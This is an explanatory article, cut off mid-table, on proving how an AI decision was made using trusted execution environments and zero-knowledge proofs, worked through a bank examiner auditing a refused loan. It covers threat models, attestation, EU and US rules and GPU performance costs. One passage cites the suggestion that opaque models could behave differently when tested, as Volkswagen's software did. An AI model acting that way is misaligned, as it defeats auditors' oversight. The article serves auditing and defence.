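# Proving how an AI decision was made: trusted execution environments and zero-knowledge proofs

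## What has to be proved about an AI decision

Verifiable inference is the use of hardware or mathematics to give an outsider evidence of how a machine-learning model produced a particular output. The two main techniques are trusted execution environments (TEEs) and zero-knowledge proofs. A TEE is a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts a running program, so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or change it. The chip can then sign a statement about the software inside. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way for one party to convince another that a computation had a certain result without revealing the private data in it. Using these proofs for machine learning is called zkML.

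Regulators want to see inside a model, but doing so may reveal trade secrets or personal data. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) places this conflict at the centre of AI auditing, and both techniques respond to it. Without other evidence, the people affected by a model's decisions usually have only the operator's word for what happened.

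A lender buys a credit model from a supplier and runs it on machines rented from a cloud company. An applicant sends in his income, debts and payment history. The model scores him below the lender's cut-off, and the lender refuses the loan. A year later, an examiner from the banking supervisor picks this refusal for review. The lender shows her a log entry with a date, a model version number, the figures from the application and the score. The lender's own software wrote that entry, and the lender's staff could have edited it at any time since.

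She could ask the lender to run the model again. A matching score would show that the lender's current model gives that score for the figures now in the file, but not that the model or the figures are the same as they were a year ago.

The log entry bundles together several claims, each of which can be false while the others are true:

- The approved model ran. The lender may have used an older or cheaper version than the one its validators tested.
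- The input was the applicant's real file. A clerk may have mistyped his income, or someone may have altered it later.
- The computation was correct. The right model on the right file still gives a wrong score if the software has a bug or takes a numerical shortcut.
- The output came from that run. The score in the log may belong to another run, or a loan officer may have typed it in.
- The run took place when the log dates it. The lender may have written the whole entry last week.
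- The model meets a standard of accuracy or fairness. This claim concerns the model's behaviour over many applicants, so evidence about one run cannot settle it.

### The basic tools

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the lender gave the supervisor a hash of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) on the day of approval, the examiner can hash the file she receives a year later and check whether the two hashes match.

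A commitment is a fingerprint that fixes data and can also hide it. One simple construction is *c* = H(*m* ‖ *r*), where H is a hash function, *m* is the data, *r* is a long random number and ‖ joins the two end to end. The random number protects data that are easy to guess. Without it, anyone could hash every plausible income and look for a match, but nobody can try every value of *r*. With a commitment, the lender can bind itself in January to one set of weights without disclosing them, and it cannot substitute another set in March.

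A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the message has not changed since. The lender could sign a decision receipt, a record that ties one output to a model, an input and a time. But if the lender alone controls the key, it can sign a false receipt as easily as a true one. The signature gives the examiner stronger evidence if the key is kept where the lender cannot use it freely, such as inside a chip.

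She then needs a reason to trust the chip's key, which she has never seen before. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. In a certificate chain, each key is used to sign the certificate for the next. The chain for the lender's machine starts with the vendor root key, which is the chip maker's top signing key, and ends with the individual chip's key.

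A nonce is a random number that the checking party sends and expects to find inside the signed answer. It prevents replay. Without one, the lender could present an answer that the chip signed in January, when the approved model was loaded, as evidence about a run in March.

TEEs combine several of these tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on running AI models in protected hardware, lists three properties of a TEE: even the operating system's kernel cannot reach its memory, debugging features are off, and it can produce a signed document, called an attestation report, to show that it is running the expected code. The report contains a measurement, which is a hash of the software and settings loaded into the TEE. In the loan case, the examiner compares this measurement with the one she expects from the approved credit software. According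 to the paper, the report can be trusted only if the private key at the root of trust has not leaked, because anyone who has the key can forge reports.

A zero-knowledge proof does not need a special chip. It has a prover, here the lender, and a verifier, here the examiner. Scaramuzza and colleagues write the statement to be proved as

C(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where C is the computation, rewritten as additions and multiplications, *x* is the public input, *y* is the public output and *w* is the witness, the private values that make the equation true. For the refused loan, *y* is the score and *x* holds the commitments to the weights and to the applicant's file. The witness *w* contains the weights and the file themselves, the random numbers used in the commitments and the intermediate values of the calculation.

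Such a proof has three defining properties. Completeness means an honest lender can always convince the examiner of a true statement. Soundness means a false statement, such as one reporting a score the committed model did not produce, has only a negligible probability of passing her check. Many practical systems guarantee soundness only against provers with limited computing power. Zero knowledge means she learns nothing about the weights or the file beyond the truth of the statement. She still sees the score, because it is part of the statement.

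### Which claims these tools can support

| Claim | Trusted execution environment | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| The approved model ran | Yes, if the measured software also checks the hash of the weights | Yes, against a commitment to the weights |
| The input was the applicant's real file | Only that these exact data went in | Only that these exact data went in |
| The computation was correct | Yes, while the hardware's isolation holds and the approved code has no bugs | Yes, for the arithmetic written into the statement |
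| The output came from that run | Yes, if the protected program signs the output | Yes, since the output is part of the statement |
| The run took place at the stated time | Only with a nonce or a trusted outside clock | Only with an outside timestamp |
| The model is accurate or fair | Only its results on a chosen test set | Only its results on a chosen test set |

Both techniques are much better at proving how the output was computed from the input than at proving that the input was correct. If the applicant's payslip was forged, or the clerk dropped a digit, a TEE will still process the wrong figure, and a proof about that figure will still verify. For stronger evidence about the input, the lender needs something from the source of the data, such as a credit report signed by the credit bureau. The protected program or the proof can then include a check of that signature.

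The date is hard to prove because the examiner arrives a year late and cannot supply a nonce for a run that has already happened. Someone else must have done so at the time. A nonce that an independent party issued on the day of the decision shows that the attestation report is no older than that day. If the lender also lodged a hash of the receipt with an outside party soon afterwards, the examiner knows that the run took place between those two times. A lender can in principle make a zero-knowledge proof from stored data long after the decision. The commitments still need a timestamp from the time of the decision, since a lender that commits to its model only after a complaint can choose which model to commit to.

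Even if all the claims about the run hold, the refusal may still be wrong. The model may have learned from discriminatory lending decisions, the lender may have set the cut-off badly, or the lender may be using a model built for credit cards to judge mortgages. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) warns that even a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies or misuses it. Scaramuzza and colleagues use proofs for well-defined statements about a computation, for instance that an approved model produced an inference on approved data, and leave the auditor to judge whether the facts comply with the rules.

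Evidence of correct execution still helps the examiner because it shows which model made the decision. If she finds that the committed model treats one group of applicants unfairly, the lender cannot claim that a different version handled this application. Proofs can also verify a model's accuracy or fairness scores on a set of test cases, but someone still has to choose the cases and decide what score is good enough.

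### Who might cheat, and why

The value of evidence depends on who had the motive and means to falsify it. In the loan case, four parties might have had both.

The lender operates the model, so it has the most ways to cheat. It can run a cheaper or harsher model than the approved one, overrule the score by hand, or rewrite the record after a complaint. It can also score the same applicant several times and keep the result it prefers, and the receipt for that run will still be genuine. Finally, it can behave properly only while it is being examined. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars' software behaved differently during tests, and consider the same deception equally possible with opaque models. This is a reason to tie evidence to each real decision and not only to a demonstration for the examiner.

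The cloud host has physical possession of the machines. If the lender pays it to run a large model, the host can save money by running a smaller one and returning plausible scores. It may also want to copy the weights or read the applicants' files. Encryption that protects data from the machine's operator exists largely for this case. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties to an inference: the model's owner, the data's owner and the service provider. Each owner wants secrecy without having to trust anyone else. Their paper is mostly about confidentiality, but the examiner's main concern is integrity, meaning that nobody changed the computation, whether or not anybody watched it.

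To win a sale or influence who gets credit, the model supplier can deliver a model built on poorer data than advertised, or one with a hidden rule that favours certain applicants. The lender may struggle to notice because, as the Federal Reserve acknowledges, vendors may withhold code, data or methodology as proprietary. Attestation and proofs do little against a defect that was in the model when the lender approved it, since they will correctly show that the approved model ran.

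The applicant can get a loan by inflating his income or leaving out a debt. If he is refused, he may claim that he submitted different figures from those the model received. A commitment to the input, made at the time and with a copy given to him, protects both sides in that dispute.

These parties can also overlap or collude. A large bank may build its own model and run it in its own building, so that the lender, the host and the supplier are one firm. In *Beyond Training*, a study of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, Ansari (2026) similarly sorts adversaries into developers, deployers, end users and those who fine-tune a model after its release. A deployer could, for example, lie about which model is running or subvert attestation. Ansari finds that fifteen of the mechanisms already have a commercial technical basis, but are ready only for settings where the deployer cooperates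 and users have low to medium capability. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings are largely one author's judgement (a second rater checked seven and agreed on five), and they concern major commercial AI providers, not banks. They still bear on the loan because the lender is the deployer, and an examiner cannot assume it will cooperate.

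### What the law requires now

In the European Union, the AI Act's *Article 12* requires that high-risk AI systems technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system is on the market. Annex III of the Act includes credit scoring among the high-risk uses, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes in its summary of the new deadlines.

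The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under its transitional rule, a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly from that date. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A private lender that starts using a credit model in 2026 and does not change its design could therefore stay outside the logging duty for years.

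Article 12 does not require attestation, nor does it require anyone to hash or sign the logs. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the period of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026), current logging typically covers inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that this is not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In the loan case, poor oversight could mean that no loan officer really reviewed the refusal, and neither a TEE nor a proof about the model can establish whether one did.

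The logs may also have been deleted by the time the examiner arrives a year later. Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Providers that are financial institutions under EU governance rules must keep them as part of their financial-services documentation, so the retention period for a bank that supplies its own model may depend on financial-services rules.

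In the United States, SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the April 2011 guidance that many descriptions of bank model risk still cite, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve lists the old letter as superseded. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its own copy of the 2011 guidance and its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

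The new guidance covers conventional statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to an ordinary credit-scoring model but not to a large language model that reads loan applications. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance describes an inventory of models, adequate documentation, validation and continued monitoring, including for models bought from vendors. It does not mention attestation or cryptographic evidence. It is also not binding. The agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC announced that the agencies plan to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

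Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, imposes a firmer US duty. Lenders must keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months after they notify the applicant of the decision, or 12 months for most business credit, according to the text on the trade site BankersOnline. That covers the examiner's year. Under the official commentary, published by the CFPB (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau), a lender whose computer decides only on the items entered from a written application may comply by keeping those items. The commentary also accepts copies from any accurate retrieval system, which can be an ordinary database, even one that the lender's own staff can edit.

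## Running the model in a trusted execution environment

A TEE can give the examiner a record that the lender's staff cannot edit without invalidating a signature. The lender starts the credit program on a protected machine, and the hardware hashes the software as it loads. The model's supplier releases the key that decrypts the weights only after checking those hashes. The program then scores the applicant and signs the result with a key that exists only inside the protected machine.

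### Starting and measuring the machine

On an ordinary rented server, the cloud company's hypervisor (the software that runs several customers' virtual machines on one computer) can read everything the lender has in memory. The lender therefore rents a confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine protected as a TEE. When the machine starts, the processor generates a new encryption key for it alone. An encryption engine in the memory controller uses this key to encrypt data on the way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back, so the applicant's income is readable only inside the processor.

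According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), a hypervisor that reads the protected memory in Intel's version gets only zeros. It can still overwrite the memory, but the processor flags the altered data, and Intel's control software can shut the virtual machine down when the machine next tries to read them. The hypervisor also still allocates memory and processor time, so the cloud company can stop the lender's machine at any time, which TEEs do not prevent.

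Encryption keeps the host out, but the examiner also needs to know what software was inside. As each component loads, the system hashes it and updates a register in the hardware by this rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

H and ‖ mean the same as in the formula for a commitment. If a register starts at zero and the machine loads a kernel *K*, a disk image *D* and the credit program *P*, the register ends at

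H(H(H(0 ‖ H(*K*)) ‖ H(*D*)) ‖ H(*P*)).

Changing any component, or the order of the components, changes the final value. The Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in many computers, uses the same technique. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) explains that software cannot write directly to the chip's registers and can only extend them by the rule above. A malicious component can therefore add hashes after it starts, but it cannot remove the one that the system recorded before running it. Since the final value does not list the components, the system also keeps an event log. A verifier can repeat the calculation from the log and check that the result matches the signed value.

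A matching measurement shows that the loaded software is identical to a reference build, but not what that build does. To establish that, someone has to read the source code, compile it and get the same measurement. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues tried this for 115 TEE applications in *They don't care about this* (2026) and succeeded with ten, three of which required unpublished information from the developers. For 88 applications, the developers had not published the source code, the reference build or either one. Many of the failures therefore come from non-disclosure, partly because the sample includes commercial products from cloud marketplaces. But 17 of the 27 applications with both items also failed. Timestamps that the compiler writes into the program are a common technical obstacle. The lender does not have to publish its credit program, but a reviewer whom the examiner trusts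 must be able to rebuild it.

### What SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP cover

Intel makes two TEEs for its processors, Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). AMD's equivalent of TDX is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). SGX differs from the other two in how much software it encloses, and so in how much the examiner must trust.

| | Intel SGX | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
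|---|---|---|---|
| Protected unit | Part of one program, called an enclave | A whole virtual machine | A whole virtual machine |
| Measurement | One hash of the enclave's initial code and data | One register fixed at launch and four that software can extend later | One hash of the virtual machine's initial state |
| Trusted parts supplied by the chip maker | Processor, low-level code and Intel's own enclaves | Processor, the TDX Module and its loaders | Processor, its microcode and the firmware of a separate security processor on the chip |
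| Trusted software inside | The enclave's code | The operating system and all programs with enough privilege | The operating system and all programs with enough privilege |

SGX leaves the least software to review. *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) explains that the operating system and the rest of the application stay outside the enclave and are untrusted. An SGX report also contains an identity derived from the developer's signing key. This identity is weaker evidence for the examiner than the measurement, since the developer can sign a different version of the program with the same key.

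In TDX, the register fixed at launch covers the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the virtual machine. The other registers record what loads afterwards, and what goes in each is partly a matter of convention. Cheng and colleagues place the kernel, the initial disk image and the boot settings in one register, whereas *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, describes the kernel in one register and the boot settings in the next. An examiner therefore has to know which layout the lender's firmware follows. The TDX Module is Intel software that runs between the hypervisor and the protected machines. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), the module, its loaders and the processor hardware each have a security version number, so a machine that runs an outdated version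 can be rejected.

Eisoldt and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP's launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware. The lender could therefore replace the operating system or the credit program without changing the measurement. Measured direct boot largely fixes this. The hypervisor writes hashes of the kernel, the initial disk image and the kernel's command line into a table inside the firmware, and the measurement includes the table. At start-up the firmware hashes the actual components and compares the results with the table. For the measurement to cover the credit program, the program must be in the initial disk image, or the command line must contain a hash of the disk that holds it.

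A cloud company may keep some control through the service it offers, even where the hardware excludes it. Eisoldt and colleagues found that all the major cloud providers control critical parts of the trusted software, and that some intervene in the attestation process.

### Adding an AI accelerator

An ordinary credit-scoring model can run on the processor alone. A large neural network needs a GPU or another AI accelerator, a separate device outside the processor's encrypted memory. The model's weights and the applicant's figures have to cross the connection between the processor and the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for protecting this data.

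In the native design, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation, and it switches off debugging and performance counters while it computes. If the data stays encrypted until it reaches the accelerator, the software on the processor only forwards it and does not need a TEE. Alternatively, a TEE on the processor can decrypt the data and re-encrypt it for the accelerator. Plaintext then exists on both devices, and a flaw in either can expose it.

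The bridge design suits accelerators without these features. The hardware attaches the accelerator to the processor's TEE, either by allowing only the TEE to reach it or by treating the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. Data cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this approach is not fully secure and may be open to some attacks, including certain side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or power use). Treating the whole virtual machine as the TEE also exposes the operating system and its services to attack. If the host can alter traffic on the connection, it might also mislead the examiner by changing the applicant's figures after the program has recorded the correct ones. The program would then put a valid signature on a wrong score.

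NVIDIA introduced native support for confidential computing with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study for the MLSys 2026 conference, Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed how it works. The GPU relies on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, so both devices must be secure.

Each GPU has a unique device key, which NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture and certifies. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and signs that key's certificate with the device key. It then uses the attestation key to sign a report, separate from the processor's. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component, such as firmware or a configuration setting. A verifier inside the confidential virtual machine compares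 the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine and a security engine on the GPU also establish a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different channels and directions. To send the applicant's figures, the software should encrypt them and place the ciphertext in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both devices can access. The GPU copies the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. A firewall blocks the host from that region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues read the whole register space of an H100 from the host, 99.78% of the fields returned zero in confidential mode. Another 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has not publicly documented what most of the registers do.

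NVIDIA's diagrams show the security engines with little explanation of what they do, and most of the engines' firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues had to infer the design from patents, the open parts of the driver and intercepted messages. It is unclear which engine produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA assigned the task to one engine in a conference talk and to another in its patents. Gu and colleagues regard this uncertainty as harmless, since both engines are inside the trusted boundary.

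The closed parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, are a more serious obstacle. They manage the transfer of model weights and user data, which in the loan case would include the applicant's figures. Gu and colleagues could see the software fetch encryption keys but could not confirm how it protected the data, and they rated both the confidentiality and the integrity of the transfer as unknown.

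On the paths Gu and colleagues could observe, the main contents were encrypted but some of the surrounding information was not. The host could read and change the pointers that mark the next command in a queue, so it might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The researchers call this a partial loss of integrity. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

Their tests used one H100. Later software lets several GPUs serve one confidential virtual machine, but traffic between Hopper GPUs such as the H100 is unencrypted. The newer HGX B200 and B300 systems encrypt it across up to eight GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Both generations still use staging buffers. The planned replacement for these buffers would let an attested GPU access the virtual machine's private memory directly. Linux gained initial support for it only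 in February 2026.

### Releasing the model's key

The supplier of the credit model does not want the lender or the cloud company to copy its weights. It can deliver them encrypted and keep the key on a key server, which releases it only to approved software. In the procedure that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The program in the TEE creates a temporary pair of keys and obtains an attestation report that contains the public key.
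2. It sends the report to the key server.
3. The server checks the report's signature and compares the measurement with those of approved programs.
4. If the report passes, the server encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The program decrypts the model's key, and then the weights, inside protected memory.

If the lender has changed the program, its measurement no longer matches the expected value and the key is not released. For models on GPUs, NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version of this check that collects evidence from both the processor and the GPU. A separate attestation service evaluates the evidence and can pass parts of it to Intel's or NVIDIA's own verification service.

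How much this protects depends on where the key server runs. The cloud company's own key service is convenient, but anyone who takes over the supplier's cloud account can rewrite the release policy and get the key. A server on the supplier's premises avoids that, but the supplier must then secure a network connection and write its own code for checking reports. A key server inside the TEE keeps the key there, but is hard to build if the TEE has no permanent storage. Wherever the server runs, its policy must refuse machines in debug mode, where an operator can watch the program. It must also reject old versions with known flaws, or an attacker can start one of them and collect the key.

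Key release gives the examiner useful but indirect evidence. It shows that the lender could not easily have run the supplier's weights outside the approved program, but not that those weights produced the refusal, since the lender may have another model that needs no key. The program's measurement may not show which weights were used either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that works with many models, and its measurement is the same whichever weights it loads. The loader must therefore hash the weights itself. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a design for running AI safety tests inside TEEs, the protected program compares the hash of the loaded model with the expected one and stops if they differ.

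### From a start-up report to a single decision

NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, rather than for each request. The report therefore exists before the applicant's file arrives, and every applicant the lender scores before the next restart shares it. The lender could attach this genuine report to a score that a loan officer typed in.

The report covers only what the hardware measured at launch, so it can also miss software that starts later. Confidential AI, which sells a confidential version of the container manager Kubernetes, found this problem in its own product. The company's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two programs on the same machine have identical attestations. In such a system, the lender's approved credit program and an unapproved one could look the same to the examiner.

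The hardware offers a way to tie later events to the report. When a program in a TDX or SEV-SNP machine requests a report, it can supply 64 bytes of its own choosing, and the hardware includes them in what it signs. The program could put a hash of each decision there and request a new report every time. But on Intel machines, for example, a separate enclave must check and sign each report before outsiders can verify it. A signing key inside the program avoids this work:

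1. At start-up, the credit program generates a key pair in protected memory. The private half never leaves.
2. The program hashes the public half with SHA-256, which takes up 32 of the 64 bytes. The other 32 can hold a nonce from an outside party.
3. The hardware signs a report with the measurement and these 64 bytes.
4. After each decision, the program signs a decision receipt with the private key.

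The examiner can then trace the receipt back to the chip maker. The public key verifies the receipt's signature, the report contains the hash of that key, and the report's signature chains back to the chip maker. If the hardware's protections held, the receipt came from a program with the approved measurement.

That program must sign only records that it has assembled itself from an actual run of the model. If it has a function that signs text from outside, the lender can obtain a receipt for any score it likes. A reviewer can confirm that the program meets this requirement only by reading its source code.

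Confidential virtual machines carry a further risk because they protect the lender's machine from the cloud company but not from the lender. If the approved disk image allows remote administrator login, the lender's staff can log in, copy the private key and sign receipts themselves. The report would still be genuine and the measurement correct. An image for this purpose should have no remote login and no way to add software after launch.

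### A receipt for the refused loan

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a design close to such a receipt. A funding agency uses a language model to help grade grant proposals, and the protected program signs a bundle for each proposal. The bundle contains the output, the measurement, the attestation report, a timestamp, and hashes of the original submission, its cleaned-up text, the complete model input and the output. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) divides similar contents among several signed statements. One identifies the model, another fixes the inputs before the computation begins, and the last ties the model and inputs to the instructions and the output.

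Adapted to the loan, with invented values, a receipt could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use to the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt number | 417 in this session | A gap in the numbers reveals a missing receipt |
| Application | A-20931 | Leads to the lender's file on the applicant |
| Model | SHA-256 hash of the weights, 7c1e…a904 | She compares it with the hash lodged when the model was approved |
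| Settings | SHA-256 hash of the cut-off and data-preparation rules, 18d3…0b7f | Shows whether the lender changed the rules around the model |
| Submitted documents | Commitment to the payslip and application form, e25a…61c8 | Allows a check against the applicant's own copies |
| Model input | Commitment to income, debts and payment history as the model received them, 90fb…3d12 | Shows whether someone has altered the figures since |
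| Output | Score 587, cut-off 620, refuse | She reads the result directly |
| Attestation | Hashes of the processor's report and, if used, the GPU's | Identifies the reports for this session |
| Time | Token from an outside timestamping service, 12 March 2026, 14:06 UTC | Shows that the result existed by then |
| Signature | Made with the session's private key over all the fields above | Fails if anyone changes a field |

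Bicakci uses plain hashes for the submission, which is reasonable for a long grant proposal. An applicant's income and debts are easier to guess, so the loan receipt uses commitments. The lender must keep the random numbers used to make them and should give the applicant a copy. Without those numbers, nobody can show a year later which figures the commitments contain.

The two input fields cover different stages, because someone or something has to turn a payslip into the figures that the model reads. In Bicakci's design this happens outside the TEE, and Bicakci acknowledges that whoever compromises the log at that stage could leave out part of a submission undetected. The lender can reduce this risk by having the program inside the TEE extract the figures, so that one signature covers both the documents and the model's input.

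The program gets the time from the timestamping service rather than its own clock. It hashes the fields above and sends the hash to the service, which signs it together with the current time. The cloud company can delay this message but cannot produce a token with an earlier time. The nonce in the start-up report sets the earliest possible date.

The receipt number can help reveal when a lender scores an applicant repeatedly and keeps the result it prefers. Runs in a session are numbered consecutively, so discarding one leaves a gap. The lender could still discard the last receipts of a session, or all of them, and start again. Bicakci recommends writing each bundle to an append-only log, where later deletions can be detected. For the loan, this works only if the program withholds the score until a log outside the lender's control has accepted the receipt.

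A lender cannot yet buy this as a standard feature from most large AI providers. Ansari found that Google and Amazon offer protected machines but do not provide TEE-based inference through their hosted model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock. Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference in their products. Bicakci describes an exception, a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine and publishes the versions it has approved. But the service's attestation covers the environment, and *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing language-model requests and responses, stresses that attesting the environment does not define how to record an individual exchange. For now, a lender that wants receipts will probably have to run the model on a rented confidential virtual machine and either build the signing program itself or commission it from the supplier.

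## How much confidential computing slows a model down

A lender that wants decision receipts has to run its model in confidential mode all the time, so the slowdown affects every application, including the many that no examiner will ever review. Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third of a model's normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands in and out of the GPU, and workloads differ greatly in how often they do that. Encryption barely affects calculations inside the GPU.

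Most of the measurements are of language models, which read and write text as tokens (words or parts of words). Throughput is the number of tokens a machine produces per second across all requests. Time to first token is the wait before an answer begins. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below are reductions in throughput compared with running the same model without confidential computing.

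### Where the time goes

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that an NVIDIA B300 GPU in confidential mode ran large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of normal speed. Copies from the processor to the GPU slowed from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, because they have to pass through an encrypted channel. Programs normally hide copying delays by doing other work while the data move, or by running several copies at once. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for each copy to finish, and copies run one at a time.

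The processor must also send the GPU a command for each piece of work, and confidential mode encrypts these commands too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that on a B200 this raised the time per command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. They estimate the cost as

extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds.

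Each step produces one token for every request in the batch, the group of requests that the GPU handles together. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and a batch of eight, a step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode. The extra 2.28 milliseconds are close to what the formula gives for the 185 or so commands that the serving software sends per step. The formula is only a rough guide. For an artificial test with 181 commands per step, it gives 2.2 extra milliseconds, but the measured difference was 3.7. When Asad and Grunseid recorded all the commands in advance and submitted them as one, the difference fell to 0.09 milliseconds.

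These delays are largely fixed, so they matter less when the GPU has more to compute between them. An extra 2.28 milliseconds adds 51% to a step of 4.51 milliseconds but less than 5% to a step of 50 milliseconds. Large models, long inputs and big batches lengthen the step. The relative slowdown is greater for short requests to a small model, and on faster GPUs, which finish each step sooner. With the same workload, Yin and Wang lost about 10% of throughput on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, although the B300 needed a newer version of the serving software.

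Loading a model is mostly copying. With standard software, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, onto a B300 in confidential mode. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening eight parallel sessions with the GPU in advance. The difference shows how poorly standard software suits confidential mode. Because they give no loading time without confidential mode, their results don't show how much the protection itself slows loading.

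A lender that loads its model once a day will hardly notice this slowdown, but one that keeps switching between models will. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, switched one H100 between three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31–41%. Attestation adds little to the start-up time. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, measured 1.16 seconds for the processor and GPU together, though they ran the verifier on the same computer and skipped some of its checks.

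A model too large for one GPU must be split across several, which exchange data as it runs. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting this traffic reduced its bandwidth by 10–18% and raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The effect on performance depends on how the operator divides the model. If the operator splits each layer across GPUs, the GPUs must combine their partial results after every layer, and longer inputs give them more to combine. In one such set-up, the performance loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as inputs grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model and a layout that avoided much of this exchange, the loss shrank from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

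Training depends even more on this traffic. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11–13% longer on eight B200s in their better configurations. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, report an average slowdown of 8.68-fold with four GPUs. They attribute it to encrypting many small messages, and sending fewer, larger ones reduced their worst case from 41.6-fold to 3.03-fold. These training slowdowns don't affect a lender that only runs a finished model.

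### What the GPU tests found

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues published the first widely cited figures. They tested three models on an H100 and an H200, one request at a time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 6.9% of its throughput on the H100 and 8.8% on the H200. A 70-billion-parameter one had no measurable loss on the H100 and lost 2.3% on the H200, but it ran at only 2.5 to 4 tokens per second, so the fixed delays added little to the time each step took. For the two smaller models, the time to first token rose by 18–26%, which users would notice more than the loss of throughput.

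NVIDIA's 2026 figures are for Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, running on its HGX B300 system. With inputs and outputs of 1,024 tokens each, confidential computing reduced throughput by 2.0–7.5% across tests with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. With inputs of 8,192 tokens, it reduced throughput by 1.0–3.6%. NVIDIA's headline claim of up to 98% of normal performance therefore describes the better results in its table. NVIDIA also recorded the time to first token but left it out of the published table.

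Tests by others on Hopper GPUs gave more varied results. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) used an H100 rented from Microsoft Azure. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), a study for Mozilla, used one rented from Google Cloud. Schambach and colleagues used their own H200.

| Test | Hardware | Model | Load | Effect of confidential mode |
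|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | One request at a time | 6.9% or 8.8% less throughput |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion | Various batch sizes and input lengths | 4.4–7.5% less throughput |
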